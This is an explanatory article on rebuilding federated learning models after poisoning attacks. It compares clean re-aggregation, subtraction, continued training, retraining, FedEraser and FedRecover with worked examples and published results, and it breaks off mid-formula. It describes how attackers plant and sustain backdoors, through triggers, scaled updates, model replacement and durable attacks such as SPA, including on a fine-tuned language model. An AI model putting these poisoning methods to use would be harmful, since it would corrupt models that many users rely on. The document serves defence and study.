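# Rebuilding a federated model from its clean participants after a poisoning attack

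## How does a poisoned participant get into a shared model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each *participant* ("client" in technical papers), such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as typed messages and photos, which are valuable for training but too private to collect.

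Keeping data private from the server also prevents it from checking that participants trained honestly. A participant who sends harmful changes can damage or steer the model that everyone else uses, which researchers call *poisoning*. Once the operator finds the culprits, it can easily exclude them, but someone still has to decide what to do with the model they helped train.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which has two co-authors at Google, names three products that used federated learning at the time: Google's Gboard keyboard, for predicting the next word; Apple's Siri, for speech recognition; and the Chinese bank WeBank, for credit-risk prediction. The paper distinguishes *cross-device* systems, in which the server picks a small fraction of thousands to billions of phones for each round, from *cross-silo* systems, in which up to about a hundred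 organisations all take part in every round. The attacks described below were simulated on public datasets, not carried out on any of these products.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server stores the *global model* as a long list of numbers, its parameters, denoted $w_t$ at round $t$. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) divides a round into three steps.

1. The server sends $w_t$ to the participants, or to a random selection of them.
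2. Participant $i$ trains on its own dataset $D_i$ and reports an *update* $g_t^i$. In the simplest case this is a gradient: for each parameter, how fast the model's error on the local data rises as that parameter increases.
3. The server combines the updates (*aggregation*) and moves the global model against the result.

The usual way to combine is an average in which a participant with more data counts for more:

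$$\mathcal{A}(g_t^1,\dots,g_t^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,g_t^i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of examples that participant $i$ holds and $|D|$ is the total. The update rule is then

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\cdot\mathcal{A}(g_t^1,\dots,g_t^n)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose three participants hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and for one parameter they report 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. The weighted average is 0.02 + 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.08, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the parameter falls by 0.04. If the smallest participant instead reports 20, the average rises to 2.06 and the parameter falls by 1.03, about 26 times as far, although that participant holds only a tenth of the data.

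The server can also average *local models*, which are the participants' copies of the global model after local training. McMahan and colleagues show that if every participant takes a single gradient step, averaging the local models gives the same result as averaging the gradients. Their method, federated averaging, lets participants take many local steps before the server averages. Either way, all participants, honest or dishonest, start each round from the previous round's output. Training can take many rounds, and Cao and colleagues used 1,000 to 2,000 even for small models.

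Participants' data usually differ in kind as well as in amount. One person's phone, for example, holds only that person's vocabulary. Researchers call such data *heterogeneous* (or "non-IID"). Because of these differences, updates from honest participants can point in quite different directions.

### Two kinds of poisoning

An attacker joins the training by registering fake participants or taking over real ones. It can then corrupt the training data and let the normal software compute a bad update (data poisoning), or skip the prescribed training and write the update itself (model poisoning). Model poisoning gives the attacker more control but usually requires breaking into the device.

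An *untargeted* attack makes the model worse in general. For example, a phone keyboard might suggest the wrong next word more often for all users. The *test error rate*, the fraction of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong, measures the damage.

A *backdoor* changes how a model responds to one trigger and leaves its ordinary behaviour alone. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car's road-sign model that classifies a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the label the attacker wants. Cao and colleagues exclude test inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's, because correct answers on those would otherwise count as successes for the attack.

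The two attacks look very different to the operator. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, ran both on three small benchmarks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and news articles to sort by topic (AG News). Their default set-up has 20 participants, six of them malicious. For the backdoor, the attackers added a trigger to a tenth of their local data: a white square in the corner of a digit, a red X on a photograph or a rare word in a sentence. The researchers retrained the clean model in the table without the attackers.

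| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 70.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 31.3% | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AG News | 90.3% | 56.8% | 88.6% | 44.2% |

Monitoring accuracy alone would reveal the untargeted attack immediately but would probably never reveal the backdoor. Untargeted attacks can be subtler than this one, though. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a loss of a few percentage points is hard to spot in a real product, because the operator has no clean model to compare against and may assume that 80% is the best accuracy the task allows.

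### Getting through the average, and staying

Averaging dilutes each participant's update, but an attacker can cancel this by scaling up its own update before sending it. If ten participants carry equal weight, each update counts for a tenth, so the attacker multiplies its update by ten. The standard backdoor works more or less this way. In the version that Cao and colleagues simulate, each malicious participant copies its training examples, adds the trigger to the copies, relabels them with the target label and trains on the originals and copies together. It then scales up the update, by a factor of ten for the handwritten digits.

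Bagdasaryan and colleagues developed an extreme form of this idea, which they called *model replacement*. The attacker prepares a complete model that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor, then scales its update so that the average is close to that model. The attack works best late in training, when honest participants' updates are small and mostly cancel. One attacker, selected in one round, brought the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, the attack reached 50% backdoor accuracy with eight compromised participants, while an attacker who could only corrupt data needed 400.

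How long the damage lasts is less settled. *CRFL* (2021), which studies attackers who act together in one round and train honestly afterwards, treats the global model as infected from that round onwards because every later model is built on the infected one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it, and regards model replacement as less realistic than a backdoor that attackers introduce gradually over many rounds. An attacker who keeps participating can counter the fading. In simulations by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, controlling fewer than 1% of participants was enough to stop the model from unlearning the backdoor. An operator who only waits for a backdoor to fade is therefore assuming that the attack was brief.

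Much of this literature is open to the fair objection that attackers might not gain enough places in a real system. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed absurdly high numbers of attackers. A quarter of the participants in a system the size of Gboard, with about a billion installations, would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or hijack them, keep them hidden from anti-abuse software and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. The researchers put the practical ceiling at 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Under plain averaging, attacks at these ceilings lowered accuracy on a handwriting benchmark from 83.4% to 81.4% for data poisoning and to 73.4% for model poisoning. They call plain averaging "highly robust", which seems generous given a ten-point loss caused by one participant in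 ten thousand. The evidence for robustness is stronger in systems with simple defences, such as a cap on the size of each update, where attacks lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings even when 1% of participants were attackers.

That study covers only untargeted attacks. Eight participants in 80,000 is 0.01%, exactly the study's upper limit for model poisoning, and that was enough for a backdoor that worked half the time against plain averaging. Cross-silo systems have a different problem, because one compromised hospital in a consortium of ten is already 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Still, recovery experiments mostly assume heavy infiltration (Cao and colleagues usually test 20 attackers among 100 participants), so their results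 apply more to a badly compromised small system than to a keyboard with a billion users.

### Why the attackers have names only after the damage

The obvious precaution is to replace the average with a rule that is harder to distort. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, both applied to each parameter separately. The *median* takes the middle reported value. The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. If five participants report 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50, the plain average is 10.16, the median is 0.2, and the trimmed mean, with one value dropped from each end, is about 0.23. If three of the five report 50, the median is 50. The trimmed mean fails sooner, when there are more extreme hostile values on one side than the rule discards.

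Even below those limits the protection is partial. For a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex losses), Yin and colleagues prove that no method can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where, in this formula, $m$ is the number of participants, $n$ the number of examples each one holds, and $\alpha$ the share of attackers. Recruiting more participants shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. The analysis also assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution. With heterogeneous data the honest values spread out, and a hostile value has more room to pass as an honest one. An attack called Little Is Enough, which Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, exploits exactly this: it shifts each parameter a small multiple of the honest updates' own spread away from their average, close enough that robust rules keep it.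 As *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) observes, such rules cannot fully cancel attackers who remain in the system.

So operators also try to identify and remove the attackers, which takes time. A single odd update may come from an unusual but honest user, so *FLDetector* (2022), a widely used detector, compares each participant's updates with predictions from that participant's past behaviour and averages the mismatch over several rounds. The re-implementation in *FedSECA* (2024) uses a window of ten rounds. During those rounds, the suspects' updates may still be going into the global model. The delay can also be much longer than the window. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify the attackers during training, because heterogeneous data made honest and malicious updates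 hard to tell apart. Some systems also use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects honest users' privacy but, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, it also prevents the server from tracing a bad update to its sender.

In the recovery problem that Cao and colleagues pose, a detector has already produced a list of suspects, which may include honest participants and miss some attackers. The server is honest and outside the attacker's control, but its global model is poisoned. It does not know in which round the attack began, so it cannot assume that an earlier copy of the model is clean. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same position, with attackers who have already taken part in many rounds and make up at most just under half of the participants. The server can exclude the suspects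 from the next round immediately, but it must decide separately whether to try to repair the model or rebuild it with the participants it still trusts, who may have to repeat much of their training.

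## How does averaging the clean participants differ from retraining from scratch?

Suppose the detector has correctly identified the clean participants. The server still has their latest local models, and it may have every update they ever sent. The rebuild that takes the least work is *clean re-aggregation*, which combines only this material and requires no new training. *Retraining from scratch* takes more work because the server starts with a fresh model and runs every round again with only the clean participants.

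Clean re-aggregation doesn't remove all of an attack's effects, even when the list of attackers is perfect. Each round starts from the previous round's global model, so once an attacker has changed that model, honest participants compute their next updates from a model that would not have existed without the attack. Deleting the attacker's own updates leaves these affected updates in place.

### Two rounds with one attacker

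A model with a single parameter, $w$, is enough to show the effect in numbers. It starts at 0. Participant A has the loss $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, so its data fit best at 2. Participant B has the loss $\tfrac12(w-4)^2$ and fits best at 4. The best value for both together is 3. With a step size of 0.5, A proposes the change $-0.5(w-2)$ and B proposes $-0.5(w-4)$. The attacker proposes +12 every time. The server adds the plain average of the three proposals to $w$. (An update here is the change itself, with the step size already included, so the server adds it.)

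| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model at the start | 0 | 5 |
| A's update | +1 | −1.5 |
| B's update | +2 | −0.5 |
| Attacker's update | +12 | +12 |
| Average | +5 | +3.33 |
| Global model at the end | 5 | 8.33 |

In a clean run, A and B would both still raise $w$ in round 2, because it would be only 1.5. In the poisoned run, they lower it, because the attacker has raised it above both of their best values.

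Short of starting again, the server has four options.

- **Average the last clean local models.** At the end of round 2, A's copy of the model stands at 3.5 and B's at 4.5. Their average is 4.0.
- **Replay the stored clean updates.** The server returns to 0 and applies the average of A's and B's old updates, round by round: 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
- **Subtract the attacker's past updates.** The attacker's share of the average was 4 in each round, so the server takes 8 away from 8.33 and gets 0.33.
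- **Continue training with clean participants only.** From 8.33 the model moves to 5.67, then 4.33, then 3.67. The distance to 3 halves in each round.

Two rounds of retraining from scratch take the model from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.25. The result is below 3 but exactly matches where the model would have been if the attacker had never joined.

The 4.0 from averaging the last local models looks respectable only because the attack was short. A and B built those local models from the global model at the start of round 2, so their average is what round 2 would have produced without the attacker. It undoes one round of the attack and keeps everything before it. Romandini and colleagues use this average as the starting point for FedUP, their repair method, and note that it excludes the attackers' contribution to that round. Letting the same attack run for ten rounds separates the options much more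 clearly:

| Operation | After 2 poisoned rounds | After 10 poisoned rounds | What the server must have stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.33 | 14.74 | nothing |
| Average the last clean local models | 4.00 | 8.80 | local models from the last round |
| Replay the clean updates | 0.50 | −37.89 | every clean update from every round |
| Subtract the attacker's updates | 0.33 | −25.26 | one running total per participant |
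| Continue with clean participants for as many rounds again | 4.33 | 3.01 | nothing |
| Retrain from scratch for the same number of rounds | 2.25 | 3.00 | nothing |

Under secure aggregation the server sees only sums, so it cannot perform any of the three operations that need individual models or updates.

### Replay and subtraction

Replay ends at −37.89 because A and B spent almost the whole attack pulling $w$ down against the attacker's +12, and replay removes the +12 but keeps their downward updates. Subtraction fails for the same reason, and with a plain average the two methods are almost the same operation. In the two-round example, the four stored clean updates add up to 1. Replay divides that sum by the two clean participants and gets 0.5, while subtraction leaves it divided by all three participants and gets 0.33.

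Stored updates from before the attack, or from its first round, match those a clean run would have produced. After one poisoned round, replay gives 1.5, the same as retraining, because A and B both started from an untouched model. From the next round on, the stored updates diverge from those of a clean run.

Cao and colleagues tested replay, which they called "historical-information-only", as a baseline for their own method, FedRecover. The server started a new model and applied the remaining participants' stored updates in each round, so the participants had nothing to do. The tests used two sets of small images (handwritten digits and clothing), shopping records and smartphone motion data, with three aggregation rules and both kinds of attack. The resulting models did little better than random guessing. FedRecover starts from the same stored updates but estimates how each one would have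 differed in a clean run.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested subtraction and wrote down what it leaves out. If $\Delta_t^a$ is the attacker's update in round $t$, $n$ the number of participants and $T$ the number of rounds, the model without the attacker's influence is

$$w'_T = w_T-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^a+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

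The first two terms are the subtraction. The last term, called the skew, corrects for the different updates that honest participants would have sent in later rounds. The server cannot compute it directly because it depends on data that only the participants hold. The formula assumes that the attacker still counts in the average but sends zeros. Under that assumption, $w$ would have been 1.67 in the two-round example, while subtraction gives 0.33, so the missing correction is 1.33.

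Their experiments had ten participants, including one attacker who planted a backdoor from the first round onwards. Everyone's data came from the same distribution. Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary inputs, then the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Task | Poisoned model | After subtraction | After continued clean training | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.9 / 98.9 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 99.2 / 77.2 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
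| Photographs (CIFAR-10, VGG16 network) | 84.1 / 96.2 | 32.9 / 0.0 | 84.2 / 94.3 | 84.3 / 3.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.7 / 96.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 86.5 | 99.6 / 0.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 / 100 | 91.6 / 5.6 | 92.2 / 100 | 92.4 / 8.9 |

Subtraction brought the attack success rate close to zero everywhere but ruined most of the image models. The low rates on the ruined models are weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, since a model that misreads nine traffic signs in ten will rarely produce the attacker's label either. Wu and colleagues argue that subtracting all the attacker's updates guarantees removal because only those updates put the backdoor in. This assumes that a backdoor already in the model doesn't affect honest updates, but their own formula includes a skew term because later honest updates do depend on earlier attacks. The measurements on the digits and the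 film reviews support their claim better than the proof does, because those models still worked after subtraction and the backdoor had almost gone.

The film-review model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Its participants were fine-tuning DistilBERT, an already extensively trained language model, so each update probably changed it only a little and the honest updates had less to compensate for. A second language task, using Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, lost about ten points with the same network, so starting from a pre-trained model does not fully protect accuracy.

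*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) uses subtraction in more favourable conditions. Vehicles jointly train a model to recognise road conditions from camera images, while attackers relabel dangerous surfaces as safe ones ("water" as "dry", for example). Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, and selected 20 in each of 60 rounds.

In every round, the server finds the two output classes where the local models disagree most, sorts the models into two groups by their changes at those outputs, and discards the group it judges poisoned. Vehicles that sent discarded models lose rating points. With the default settings, three consecutive detections permanently exclude a vehicle. The server then subtracts from the global model the sum of that vehicle's accepted updates, divided by the average number of models the server accepted in the rounds concerned.

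Liu and Papadimitratos acknowledge the correction for later rounds but leave it out. They argue that it stays small when the server subtracts early in training, which is consistent with the one-parameter example, where the error is zero after one poisoned round and then grows. Their system has two further advantages over the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The filter keeps most poisoned models out of the average, and if it catches every model from an attacker, the server has nothing to subtract for that attacker. Training also continues after the subtraction, so later clean rounds can repair some of the damage it causes. They report performance comparable to a system under no attack, but this result comes from the filter, the exclusions and the subtraction together, so it gives little support for subtracting a long history from a finished model.

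### Why more clean training may not be enough

In the one-parameter example, ten more rounds with the clean participants bring a badly poisoned model to 3.01, almost the same as retraining. This works because the loss is shaped like a single bowl, so wherever $w$ is, the honest updates move it towards the bottom, in larger steps the further away it is. Such a loss is called *strongly convex*. Cao and colleagues prove a related result for strongly convex losses. If participants supply exact updates, the distance between a recovered model and the retrained one shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, wherever the recovered model started. They warn that the loss of a neural network may not be strongly convex.

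Many parameter settings of a neural network fit the clean data about equally well, and some of them contain the backdoor. The clean data include no triggers, so a model that misbehaves only on triggered inputs makes no extra mistakes on the clean data, and clean participants have little reason to change it.

Suppose the example has a second parameter, $v$, that controls the response to the trigger, with 0 meaning no backdoor. Neither A's loss nor B's depends on $v$, so their updates never change it. The attacker adds 3 in each round, which raises $v$ by 1 after averaging. After two rounds $v$ is 2, and no amount of clean training changes it. Averaging the last clean local models gives 1, which again undoes only one round of the attack. Replay and subtraction both return $v$ to 0, but they push $w$ far from where it should be.

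The table from Wu and colleagues shows the same pattern. Subtraction removed the backdoor but hurt performance on the main task, while continued clean training preserved that performance but left attack success between 76% and 100% across all their models. They also tried subtracting first and then having the honest participants train the damaged model, as an earlier method called NTL does. On the photographs, this gave 84.3% accuracy and 0.6% attack success, about as good as retraining, although it requires further rounds of training from the participants.

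In real networks, ordinary behaviour and the backdoor share parameters, so clean training usually erodes a backdoor somewhat. Romandini and colleagues measured this erosion by running FedUP without its central step, which sets to zero the parameters where attackers and honest participants disagree most. They excluded the attackers from a backdoored photograph classifier and let the others train for ten rounds. The attack weakened at first but remained more effective than on a retrained model. It faded faster when participants' data were heterogeneous, which Romandini and colleagues attribute to more varied updates overwriting more of what the attackers left. The data in Wu and colleagues' experiments were not heterogeneous, which may partly explain why their backdoors survived so well.

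Ten rounds is a short test, and an operator might reasonably hope that a few hundred would finish removing the backdoor. Research on attacks offers evidence about longer clean training, because researchers often test a backdoor's durability by withdrawing the attackers and letting honest participants continue.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes Chameleon, an attack designed to stay effective after the attackers stop taking part. Neurotoxin, another attack designed to last, has become a standard point of comparison, and newer attacks outlast it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compared Neurotoxin with a new attack on a system protected by FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. The attackers took part for 400 rounds. After they left, Neurotoxin's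 success rate declined gradually, but the new attack's rate stayed high and the global model did not return to a clean state.

In a longer test in *SPA* (2025), three attackers were active between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, with no defence in place, and training then continued to round 3,000. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack, while all but one of the older attacks tested faded quickly. According to the paper, older attacks push the model in unusual directions, which honest updates gradually dilute. SPA instead makes triggered inputs resemble the target class in the network's internal representation. Honest participants keep training the model to recognise that class, so their updates do not conflict with the backdoor.

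*STAIN-FL* (2026), which simulates attacks on federated surveillance systems, found that a stronger backdoor does not necessarily last longer. When attackers poisoned every round, the backdoor was strong, but its success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds after they left. When they poisoned only occasionally, this took 250 rounds. In the most persistent configuration, under plain averaging, the success rate never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attackers left. The success rate fell quickly until it reached 40%, then very slowly.

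These papers introduce attacks, so the researchers had every reason to choose settings where their own attack does well. Their results also differ on ordinary backdoors, which mostly faded fast in the SPA experiments and barely faded in those of Wu and colleagues. The timing of the attack may explain some of this, since SPA's attackers had 100 rounds late in training and the attacker of Wu and colleagues was present from the start. Continued training is a poor plan in practice because the operator cannot see whether it is working. Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they chose the trigger, but an operator who does not know the trigger has only the ordinary accuracy to go by and cannot tell when to stop.

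### What retraining from scratch guarantees

Retraining prevents contamination through the shared starting model because the server goes back to the parameters as they stood before any participant contributed. These may be random numbers or, as in the film-review experiment, a published pre-trained model. Only the trusted subset takes part in the new training, so every round starts from a model that the removed participants have not influenced. Nothing they sent can reach the final model, regardless of what the attack was, when it began, or whether anyone identifies the trigger. Researchers who study recovery therefore use retraining as their standard of comparison.

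More than one model can satisfy the guarantee, because training involves randomness in the initial parameters, the server's selection of participants in each round, and the order in which each participant goes through its data. Two retraining runs with different random seeds give different networks, both equally free of the attackers. Retraining therefore defines a distribution of models. To show that a method that uses fewer resources matches retraining, a researcher has to show that the recovered model behaves like a typical member of that distribution, which takes several runs. Wu and colleagues, for example, average each result over five runs.

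The guarantee also does not mean that the attack success rate will be zero. The retrained film-review model gave the attacker's label to 8.9% of triggered reviews, although no attacker had contributed to it, because it misclassifies some reviews and some of those errors happen to match the attacker's label. A recovery method that leaves 9% on this task has done as well as retraining, while 9% on the traffic signs, where the retrained model scored 0%, would suggest that part of the backdoor is still there. The 20% level in STAIN-FL would need to be compared with a retrained model's rate on the same task to tell how much of it comes from the attack and how much from ordinary error.

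Retraining also doesn't guarantee an accurate model, since it uses the same aggregation rule as before and data from fewer participants. When Cao and colleagues made their participants' data extremely heterogeneous, the retrained models also had high error rates, because the aggregation rules work badly on such data even without an attack.

### What it costs

Retraining requires every trusted participant to repeat all its work. In the standard handwritten-digit experiment of Cao and colleagues, the 80 honest participants each repeat all 2,000 rounds, producing 160,000 new updates for a small network that classifies single digits. The retraining runs of Romandini and colleagues needed only 19 to 75 rounds, but each participant processed its entire local dataset one to three times per round, compared with a single batch of 32 images in the experiment of Cao and colleagues. Round counts from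 different papers are therefore a poor guide to the total work.

Retraining could require less communication if participants trained for longer in each round and exchanged models less often. Cao and colleagues tried this on the handwritten digits after an untargeted attack. Retraining needed fewer rounds as the number of local batches per round increased, but up to about 30 batches it still needed more rounds than FedRecover, which spares participants most of the work. At 50 batches, retraining used 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation. That might be acceptable for hospitals with their own servers and a slow approval process for each exchange, but on phones the extra computation would drain the battery.

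Cao and colleagues point out that some honest participants leave after training, for instance because of privacy concerns. A retrained model cannot learn from their data, although the original model still benefits from it. The server may have kept their old updates, but any computed during the attack have the contamination described above. The loss is greatest in small consortia with heterogeneous data, where one departed hospital may have held most of the examples of a particular disease.

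As Romandini and colleagues note, nobody can safely use the compromised model while retraining runs, so the service is unavailable or unsafe until the new model is ready. Continued clean training has the same drawback, and its end is less certain. Subtraction takes effect at once but often leaves a model too inaccurate to use.

Retraining from scratch removes the influence of only those participants whom the server excluded. It gets its list of trusted participants from the same detector as every less demanding method, so it cannot correct a mistake in that list. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, attackers whom the detector missed resumed the attack during recovery, and retraining lets them attack in every round. Suppose the detector in the one-parameter example flags B instead of the attacker. Two rounds of retraining with A and the attacker put $w$ at 11.38, further from the correct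 value of 3 than the poisoned model at 8.33, because the attacker now supplies half of the average instead of a third.

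## How can stored updates replace most of the retraining?

An honest participant's stored update is correct for the model it trained on, but that model was poisoned. If the server could work out what the participant would have sent from a clean model, it could rerun the training without anyone training again. Two well-known methods, FedEraser and FedRecover, approximate this. Both start from the initial model, which no attacker had touched, and move forward round by round, correcting the stored updates along the way. In FedEraser, participants train briefly in every round that the server replays. In FedRecover, they compute full new updates in about one round in nine, and the server estimates the rest.

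### A new direction with the old size

Liu, Ma and colleagues introduced FedEraser in *Federated Unlearning* (2020) as a method of *federated unlearning*, which means removing one participant's influence from a federated model without full retraining. *Federated Unlearning* (2024), a survey with the same main title, describes most such methods as faster forms of retraining that keep as much of the earlier training as they can.

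During normal training, the server stores the participants' updates at fixed intervals, such as every second round. To remove a participant, it goes through the stored rounds in order and performs the same four steps for each.

1. Each remaining participant receives the current rebuilt model and trains it briefly, for instance for half the usual number of local passes.
2. The server gives each new update the length of the same participant's stored update.
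3. It averages the results, weighted by data size.
4. It adds the average to the rebuilt model and moves on to the next stored round.

The second step is *calibration*. If $U$ is the stored update and $\widehat U$ the one from the short run, the calibrated update is

$$\widetilde U=\lVert U\rVert\,\frac{\widehat U}{\lVert \widehat U\rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. For a model with two parameters, suppose the stored update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the short run gives (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The calibrated update is (3, −4). A short run usually shows which way the parameters should move but covers only part of the distance, and the stored update supplies the missing length. The first round needs no calibration, because everyone's stored update started from the untouched initial model.

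The expected speed-up is the storage interval divided by the fraction of local training that participants repeat. Liu and colleagues recommend an interval of 2 and a fraction of one half, which gives a factor of 4. A factor of 2 comes from skipping every other round, so the rebuilt model takes half as many steps as the original.

Liu and colleagues tested FedEraser on small networks that 20 participants had trained on census records, shopping records, handwritten digits and photographs. They removed one honest participant. FedEraser was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast as retraining, and its accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.61 percentage points on average. On the photographs it reached 56.2%, compared with 40.8% for replaying the stored updates without calibration. Replay did far worse in Cao and colleagues' tests, but they removed 20 attackers from 100 participants, who probably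 distorted the others' updates much more than one honest participant in 20 would.

The experiments therefore don't test recovery from poisoning. Liu and colleagues checked the removal with membership inference, an attack meant to detect whether a model was trained on a particular record. On the photographs, the attack's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, maximum 1) fell from 0.951 on the original model to 0.629 on the rebuilt one, slightly lower than on a retrained model. This is good evidence that FedEraser can remove the influence of a participant who behaved normally, but weaker evidence that it can remove a backdoor, which an attacker plants deliberately and amplifies.

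Calibration removes the attack's influence from the directions of the updates but leaves some of its influence in their sizes, as the one-parameter example shows. In round 2, A's and B's updates both raise $w$ from 1.5. Their stored sizes are 1.5 and 0.5, so the average step is +1 and $w$ reaches 2.5, compared with 2.25 under retraining. By round 3 of the attack, the poisoned model had moved so far from A's and B's best values that their stored sizes are 3.17 and 2.17. A's update now lowers $w$ and B's raises it, so the average step is −0.5 and $w$ falls to 2.0, away from the correct value of 3, while retraining reaches 2.63.

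One of Liu and colleagues' results also suggests that calibrated steps introduce errors. On the shopping records, lengthening the storage interval from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on the removed participant's data from 81.3% to 93.7%. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model may simply have been better, though Liu and colleagues suspect that longer intervals leave more of the removed participant's influence in it. It is odd that a rebuild with a tenth of the stored rounds was more accurate than one with all of them, unless each calibrated round does a little damage.

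### Estimating what a participant would have sent

FedRecover corrects the size as well as the direction. The server stores every participant's update and the global model from every round. In round $t$ of the rebuild, let $\bar w_t$ be the original global model, $\bar g_t^i$ the gradient that participant $i$ sent for it, and $\hat w_t$ the recovered model. The server estimates the participant's gradient at the recovered model as

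$$\hat g_t^i=\bar g_t^i+H_t^i(\hat w_t-\bar w_t)$$

$H_t^i$ is the *Hessian*, a table of numbers that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, with one entry for every pair of parameters. The Hessian can vary between the two models, so the formula requires its average along the straight line between them. Similarly, a car's present speed can be calculated exactly from an earlier speed and its average acceleration since then, even if the acceleration varied.

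In the one-parameter example, the losses are quadratic with a Hessian of 1 everywhere. At the poisoned value of 5, A's gradient was 3 and B's was 1. The recovered model in round 2 is at 1.5, which is 3.5 lower, so the estimated gradients are 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 for A and 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 for B. Their average is −1.5, and moving against it with a step size of 0.5 takes $w$ to 2.25, the same value as in retraining.

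For a neural network, the server cannot compute the Hessian because it depends on private data. The Hessian would also be enormous, with a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. These take up 4 TB at four bytes each, and every participant has a different Hessian in every round. But the server only needs the product of the Hessian with one vector, the difference between the two models. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, approximates this product from a few past observations.

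Each observation comes from a participant computing an exact gradient at the recovered model. The server subtracts the gradient that participant sent in the same round of the original training, and it subtracts that round's original global model from the recovered one. This gives a pair of differences, $\Delta g$ and $\Delta w$, that satisfy $\Delta g=H\Delta w$. If the model had one parameter, a single pair would determine the Hessian, since $H=\Delta g/\Delta w$, but with a million parameters each pair gives only the change in the gradient along one direction. L-BFGS starts by assuming the same curvature in all directions, then adjusts that estimate to fit the stored pairs.

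Cao and colleagues keep only two pairs per participant. These cover two directions out of a million, but the approximation only has to work in the direction from the original model to the recovered one. If that direction changes slowly from round to round, recent pairs cover much of it. Each participant needs its own pairs because its data determine the curvature. FLDetector uses a similar prediction to find attackers but shares one approximate Hessian among all participants. When Cao and colleagues tried a shared Hessian for recovery, accuracy was sometimes close to random guessing.

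### Four safeguards against accumulating errors

Each estimated update changes the recovered model that later estimates start from, so an error in one affects those that follow. The server therefore requests exact updates from participants in four situations. The error rates below are for recovery from an untargeted attack with one safeguard missing.

| Safeguard | When participants compute exact updates | Default setting | Test error without it, digits | Test error without it, shopping records |
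|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | in the first rounds | 20 rounds | cannot run | cannot run |
| Periodic correction | at regular intervals | every 10 rounds | 37% | 35% |
| Abnormality fixing | when an estimate contains a very large value | one in a million | 26% | 14% |
| Final tuning | in the last rounds | 5 rounds | 9% | 18% |
| None missing | | | 7% | 13% |

Warm-up supplies the first pairs. The first round provides no curvature information because the recovered and original models are still identical, so both differences are zero. Periodic correction later replaces old pairs with new ones as the recovered model changes.

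Abnormality fixing applies to one participant at a time. If any value in an estimated update exceeds a threshold, the server discards the estimate and asks that participant for an exact update. For each round of the original training, the server finds a value exceeded by at most one in a million entries in the remaining participants' stored updates, and it uses the largest of these values as the threshold. A strong attack can inflate honest updates, as it did in the one-parameter example, so the threshold may be looser than one set from a clean history.

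Final tuning addresses an instability that Cao and colleagues noticed in their method. If the rebuild ends on an estimated round, the error in that estimate affects the quality of the model. Ending with five exact rounds lowered the average error and made the results more consistent in ten runs on the shopping records, but it made little difference on the digits.

If abnormality fixing never triggers, the number of exact rounds is easy to calculate. With $T$ rounds in total, $T_w$ for warm-up, $T_f$ for final tuning and a correction every $T_c$ rounds, it is

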